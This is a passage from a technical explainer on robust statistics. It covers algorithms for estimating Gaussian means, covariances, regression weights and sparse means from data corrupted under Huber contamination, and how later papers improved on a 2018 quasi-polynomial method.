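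If both inner blocks are close to the identity, the inliers whose V-part is exactly v have W-parts that follow a Gaussian with mean close to Av. Estimating this mean for enough different v would reveal A, and the algorithm for the mean can do that. In practice, no two samples share exactly the same V-part, so the algorithm uses samples with nearby V-parts:

1. Draw many random points v in V from a Gaussian with covariance 2I.
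2. For each v, accept each sample x with probability exp(−|x_V − v|²/2), where x_V is the V-part of x.
3. Run the mean algorithm on the W-parts of the accepted samples.
4. Find the matrix B for which Bv best fits the estimated means, and return 2B as the estimate of A.

The factor of 2 arises because the V-parts of accepted inliers centre on v/2. The acceptance rule pulls them towards v, while the Gaussian they come from pulls them towards 0.

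Outliers may cluster around one value of v and make up far more than a fraction ε of the samples accepted there. To limit this effect, the algorithm draws v from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance 2I, whose density is proportional to exp(−|v|²/4). An inlier's chance of acceptance is proportional to the same factor, which therefore cancels when the share of outliers is averaged over v. Each outlier then adds the same amount to the average wherever the adversary puts it, and the average share is of order ε. Since the share at any particular v is unknown, the algorithm tries the values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, and uses a standard test to pick the estimate that fits the data best.

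This procedure works only if V has few dimensions. For a typical v, it accepts about 1.5% of the inliers when V has five dimensions and fewer than one in 10¹⁸ when V has fifty. Because step 1 keeps V to order log(1/ε) dimensions, a polynomial number of samples is enough. Theorem 17 bounds the Frobenius error of the completed matrix by a constant times η plus a term of order ξ², where η is the error of the two inner blocks. The ξ² term is of order ε²·log²(1/ε), which is negligible for small ε.

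### When the mean is also unknown

To handle an unknown mean, the algorithm splits 2n samples into n pairs and replaces each pair with its difference divided by √2. The mean cancels, and the scaled difference of two inliers has the same covariance as the original distribution. However, one outlier corrupts its whole pair. For example, 100 outliers among 10,000 points can corrupt 100 of the 5,000 differences, which raises the corrupted fraction ε from 1% to 2%.

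An inlier is lost when it is paired with an outlier, but the contamination is still additive because the samples come in random order, so the adversary cannot choose which inliers are lost.

The algorithm estimates the covariance from the differences and uses the estimate to rescale a fresh set of samples. The covariance of the rescaled samples is within order ε of the identity. The algorithm then runs a version of the mean algorithm that tolerates this error, and undoes the rescaling. Each stage increases the error by at most a constant factor, so the total error is still of order ε.

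### The running time and the barrier

Theorem 2 is the guarantee for an unknown covariance from the first section, with a total variation error of at most Cε. Its running time is polynomial in the number of samples n and

(1/ε)^O(log⁴(1/ε)).

Corollary 1 gives the same guarantee, with a running time of the same form, when the mean is unknown too.

For ε = 0.01, log⁴(1/ε) is about 450. Ignoring constants, the bound is 100⁴⁵⁰, or 10⁹⁰⁰ steps, so the result is purely theoretical. The bound seems looser than necessary, because the slowest part, the net over k quadratics, takes 2^O(k) time by Theorem 10. Using this lowers the power of the logarithm in the exponent from four to three, but 2⁴⁵⁰ is still about 10¹³⁵ steps. In 2024, this was still the fastest known algorithm with an error of order ε, according to *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination*.

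Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) explain why their approach cannot easily be made polynomial in 1/ε. Near the end, when ξ is of order ε, the outliers' average Q may be only of order k, so the filter's cut-off cannot be much higher than k. But the cut-off must also be high enough that almost no inliers lie beyond it. A single term of Q, such as (x₁² − 1)(x₂² − 1), exceeds k with a probability of about exp(−√k). For this probability to be as small as ε, k must be at least log²(1/ε). A brute-force search exponential in k then takes at least about (1/ε)^log(1/ε) steps, which is quasi-polynomial.

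Better tail bounds might therefore reduce k from log⁴(1/ε) towards log²(1/ε), but no further. At ε = 0.01, log²(1/ε) is about 21 and 2²¹ is about two million, so this would be a huge reduction, again ignoring constants.

Diakonikolas et al. conclude that a polynomial running time seems to need "fundamentally new ideas". Their argument applies only to algorithms that reduce the problem to k quadratics and then search by brute force, so it does not prove that the problem itself is hard. The statistical query bounds do not prove this either, because they concern replacement contamination.

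## How later work used and improved the method

For several years after the 2018 paper, anyone estimating a Gaussian mean from contaminated data had to choose between accuracy and speed. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers developed algorithms whose running time is roughly proportional to the size of the data, but their error was of order ε·√log(1/ε). The 2018 algorithm reached order ε, but its running time and sample size were far larger. In *A Unified Approach to Robust Mean Estimation* (2019), Prasad, Balakrishnan and Ravikumar similarly complained that the sample sizes of recent efficient estimators for Huber contamination had been proved only to be polynomial in the dimension.

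### The mean in almost linear time

When the covariance is the identity, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) removed the need to choose between optimal error and a fast running time. Under Huber contamination, their algorithm has an error of order ε/c and a running time of order nd + (1/ε)^(2+c), ignoring logarithmic factors. The user picks c between 0 and 1, and nd is the number of entries in the data. For d = 100, ε = 0.05, n = 40,000 and c = 1/2, the first term is four million and the second is about 1,800, so the size of the data mostly determines the running time.

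The figure of 40,000 is d/ε², the new sample size without its logarithmic factors. The corresponding figure for the 2018 bound is 4 × 10¹⁴. The logarithmic factors make both numbers much larger. With every unspecified constant set to 1, the detailed bound in the 2023 paper is about 5 × 10¹¹ points, and the 2018 bound is about 8 × 10¹⁹. The proofs require samples of these sizes, but the algorithms may well work with much less data. The 2023 paper contains no experiments to test this.

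The 2023 proof requires fewer samples because it relaxes the conditions that the 2018 proof placed on the inliers. The medians have to be accurate only to within order ε, which takes about d/ε² samples.

To save time, a later paper changed how the filter picks its directions. In each round, the 2018 filter always uses the top eigenvectors of the sample covariance, so outliers in other directions survive. The filter may therefore need many rounds, and its total time grows like nd².

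The new algorithm uses random directions instead. Let B be the sample covariance minus the identity, apart from small corrections, so that its eigenvalues are the excess variances. The algorithm draws a random Gaussian vector and multiplies it by B about log d times. Each multiplication scales the vector's component along an eigenvector by the excess variance there. Components with little excess become negligible, leaving a random mixture of all the directions with the most excess variance. The multi-directional filter then scores the points along many such mixtures. It can therefore catch outliers that are perpendicular to a few fixed eigenvectors, and one round acts on all the high-variance directions together.

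The proof tracks the sum of the excess variances, each raised to the power 2·log d. Every round of filtering reduces this sum by at least 1%, and the number of rounds is at most a power of log(d/ε).

However, the filter needs directions that are nearly perpendicular, and the random vectors may all point the same way. Suppose that in 100 dimensions one direction has twice the excess variance of each of the others. After five multiplications, its component has grown 32 times as much as any other, so its expected square is about ten times the sum of the other 99 expected squares.

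The algorithm checks for this by drawing pairs of random vectors and measuring the angles between them. If too many pairs are far from perpendicular, it finds the dominant direction, sets it aside and continues in the space perpendicular to it. Removing that direction also shrinks the sum tracked in the proof, because the direction accounted for a substantial part of it.

When the excess variance in the remaining space is of order ε, the sample mean is accurate there. The algorithm has set aside at most a power of log(d/ε) directions, which is still too many for a brute-force search, so it runs the 2018 method on them with fresh data. That method is slow in high dimensions but fast enough in this smaller space.

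### From means to regression

Linear regression estimates how an output y depends on d inputs, X. In the Gaussian version, y is a weighted sum of the inputs plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and the task is to find the vector of weights, b. The inputs have mean zero and identity covariance. The smallest achievable error is of order σε, but every known polynomial-time method had an error of at least order σε·√log(1/ε). In 2021 Bakshi and Prasad asked whether a polynomial-time algorithm could achieve an error of order σε.

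Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) answered yes by turning the problem into mean estimation. An older way to do this uses the fact that yX has mean b. But yX is skewed and has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so its medians do not give its mean, and methods that use yX have error of order σε·log(1/ε).

The new reduction looks at the inputs that go with a particular output. Among the inliers with y = a, the inputs follow a Gaussian with mean (a/s²)·b, where s² is the variance of y. An existing algorithm first supplies a rough estimate of b. Subtracting its predictions from the outputs leaves a problem in which b has length at most of order σε·log(1/ε), and the covariance of the selected inputs is then almost the identity. The remaining steps are:

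1. Estimate s robustly and choose a at random between −s and s.
2. Keep the samples whose output is within s/log(1/ε) of a.
3. Run the mean algorithm on their inputs and multiply the result by s²/a.

Choosing *a* at random protects against outliers that crowd into one range of outputs. For ε = 0.01, the interval in step 2 contains roughly 15% of the inliers. If an adversary knew *a*, they could give every outlier an output inside the interval, and about 6% of the selected samples would be outliers. With a random *a*, outliers make up about 1.5% of the selected samples on average, wherever the adversary puts them.

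The 2018 paper had used much the same device to recover the covariances between its spaces V and W.

### Sparse data

In some problems d is very large but only a few coordinates matter. A mean is k-sparse if at most k of its d coordinates are nonzero. *Robust Sparse Estimation for Gaussians with Optimal Error under Huber Contamination* (2024), by Diakonikolas, Kane, Karmalkar, Pensia and Pittas, gives a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates such a mean with error of order ε. It needs about k²·log d/ε² samples, ignoring powers of log(1/ε). For k = 10, d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.05, this is about 550,000, while d/ε² is 400 million.

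Exhaustive search over all sets of k coordinates needs only about k·log d/ε² samples, but its running time grows like d^k. There is evidence that fast algorithms need about k times as many samples.

Finding the sparse direction with the most variance is computationally hard, so the algorithm instead searches for the largest entries of the sample covariance minus the identity, taking at most k entries from each of at most k rows. This is easy because the best choice in each row does not depend on the other rows. The algorithm lists the coordinates of this block of entries, removes them from the matrix and repeats the search until it has log(1/ε) blocks. If the blocks' average excess is above order ε, it scores the points on all the blocks together and filters. Otherwise it stops, runs the 2023 mean algorithm on the listed coordinates and uses the sample mean for the rest. The list has at most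 about k²·log(1/ε) coordinates, which is why the sample size depends on k².

The regression method carries over and reaches an error of order σε with a similar number of samples. *RobustLDS* (2026), which studies learning linear dynamical systems from corrupted data, cites the regression results of the 2023 and 2024 papers as prior work.

### A covariance with one spike

The 2024 paper also makes some progress on the covariance. It considers Gaussians with covariance I + ρvvᵀ, where v is a sparse vector of length 1. The variance is 1 + ρ along v and 1 in every perpendicular direction. ρ is called the strength of the spike. Finding v is a simple case of principal component analysis, which looks for the directions in which data vary most.

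If ρ lies between a constant times ε·log(1/ε) and 1, the algorithm estimates v with error of order ε/ρ. For ε = 0.01, this range starts at about 0.046, ignoring the constant. The algorithm takes ρ as an input, so its estimate of v also gives an estimate of the whole covariance, with Frobenius error of order ε. Even without sparsity, the only earlier algorithm with error of order ε was the 2018 one, which runs in quasi-polynomial time.

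The algorithm starts with a rough estimate w of v and keeps the samples whose component along w lies in a narrow, randomly placed interval. In the directions perpendicular to w, the mean of these samples is proportional to the part of v that w misses, so the mean algorithm can be used to correct w.

This avoids the slowest part of the 2018 covariance algorithm, which searches over quadratics on W, the space without large excess variance. With one spike, the covariance perpendicular to w is already within order ε of the identity, so the search is unnecessary. A general covariance can differ slightly from the identity in many directions of W at once, and the new reduction does not handle that case.

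Diakonikolas and colleagues (2024) call their range of ρ "somewhat restricted". If ρ is at most of order ε, the identity matrix is already an accurate enough estimate of the covariance. The result therefore leaves out the weak spikes with ρ between ε and ε·log(1/ε).

### General covariance matrices

By late 2026, apparently no one had published a polynomial-time algorithm that estimates a general covariance with Frobenius error of order ε, or a lower bound that rules one out. Diakonikolas and colleagues (2023) listed the problem as open.

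A footnote in the 2023 paper gives the error of the 2016 method with unknown covariance as ε·√log(1/ε), while Diakonikolas and colleagues (2017) give ε·log(1/ε). The two figures probably measure different things, so the smaller one need not mean that polynomial-time methods were already closer to this goal. The footnote belongs to a passage about estimating the mean, and a covariance error of order ε·log(1/ε) allows a mean error of order ε·√log(1/ε).

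The mean is also harder to estimate when the covariance is unknown. According to the 2023 paper, fast statistical query and low-degree algorithms then need about d² samples to reach any error well below √ε. With unlimited running time, a number of samples proportional to d is enough for an error of order ε.

Regression has a similar gap when the covariance of the inputs is unknown. Under replacement contamination, *On efficient robust regression with subquadratic samples* (2026) lists an exponential-time method that achieves error σε with d/ε² samples. It also lists a polynomial-time method, which has error σε·log(1/ε) and uses about d²/ε² samples. According to the paper, the best trade-off for polynomial-time algorithms "remains unknown".

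Other recent work on covariance has focused on reducing the number of samples needed. *SoS Certificates for Sparse Singular Values and Their Applications* (2024) gives polynomial-time methods that need less data when the corruption rate is lower. *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025) needs only about d samples, up to logarithmic factors, when ε is well below 1/√d. Earlier fast methods needed about εd² samples. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.001, ignoring logarithmic factors, this reduces the requirement from about 100,000 samples to about 10,000.

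Both papers measure error in the worst single direction, so their results do not settle the 2018 paper's question, which is about error in Frobenius norm. In 100 dimensions, an estimate that is off by 1% in every direction has an error of 0.01 in the worst direction but 0.1 in Frobenius norm.

### The factor of √2 and the floor

For the mean, the 2018 paper's stated guarantee is √2 times the lower bound, because of Jung's theorem. *Beyond Catoni* (2023) shows that the factor from Jung's theorem is unavoidable in a related problem, where the inliers may follow any distribution with variance at most 1 in every direction. The best possible error in that problem is about √(2ε) in one dimension and √(2d/(d + 1)) times as large in d dimensions, a factor that approaches √2 as d grows.

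The proof does not cover Gaussians, and a short calculation suggests that the factor is avoidable for them. When ε = 0.01, the equilateral triangle from the discussion of the mean algorithm has sides of 0.025 and a radius of 0.0145. Under Huber contamination, the adversary can make any two of its corners look equally plausible as the true mean. To do this for all three, the density of the contaminated data must be at least 0.99 times each of the three Gaussian densities at every point. This is possible only if the pointwise maximum of the three Gaussian densities integrates to at most 1/0.99, or about 1.010. It integrates to about 1.015, so enough data would rule out at least one corner.

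The largest triangle that the adversary can hide has a radius of about 0.0097, which is below the lower bound of 0.0125. In any dimension, the adversary can force a ball of a given radius with the least corruption by using two opposite points, as in the one-dimensional lower bound. So with unlimited time and data, an error of √(π/2)·ε should be achievable to leading order. But this requires comparing whole densities instead of medians along lines, and no polynomial-time algorithm for doing so appears to have been published.

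Algorithms can get below the error floor only when the adversary is weaker. *Efficient Multivariate Robust Mean Estimation Under Mean-Shift Contamination* (2025) assumes that the outliers are themselves Gaussian samples with shifted means. The error can then be made arbitrarily small, but even in one dimension the number of samples needed grows exponentially in one over the square of the error. *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (2026) studies a model related to missing data, in which the error can also be made arbitrarily small, even when the adversary affects more than half of the samples.
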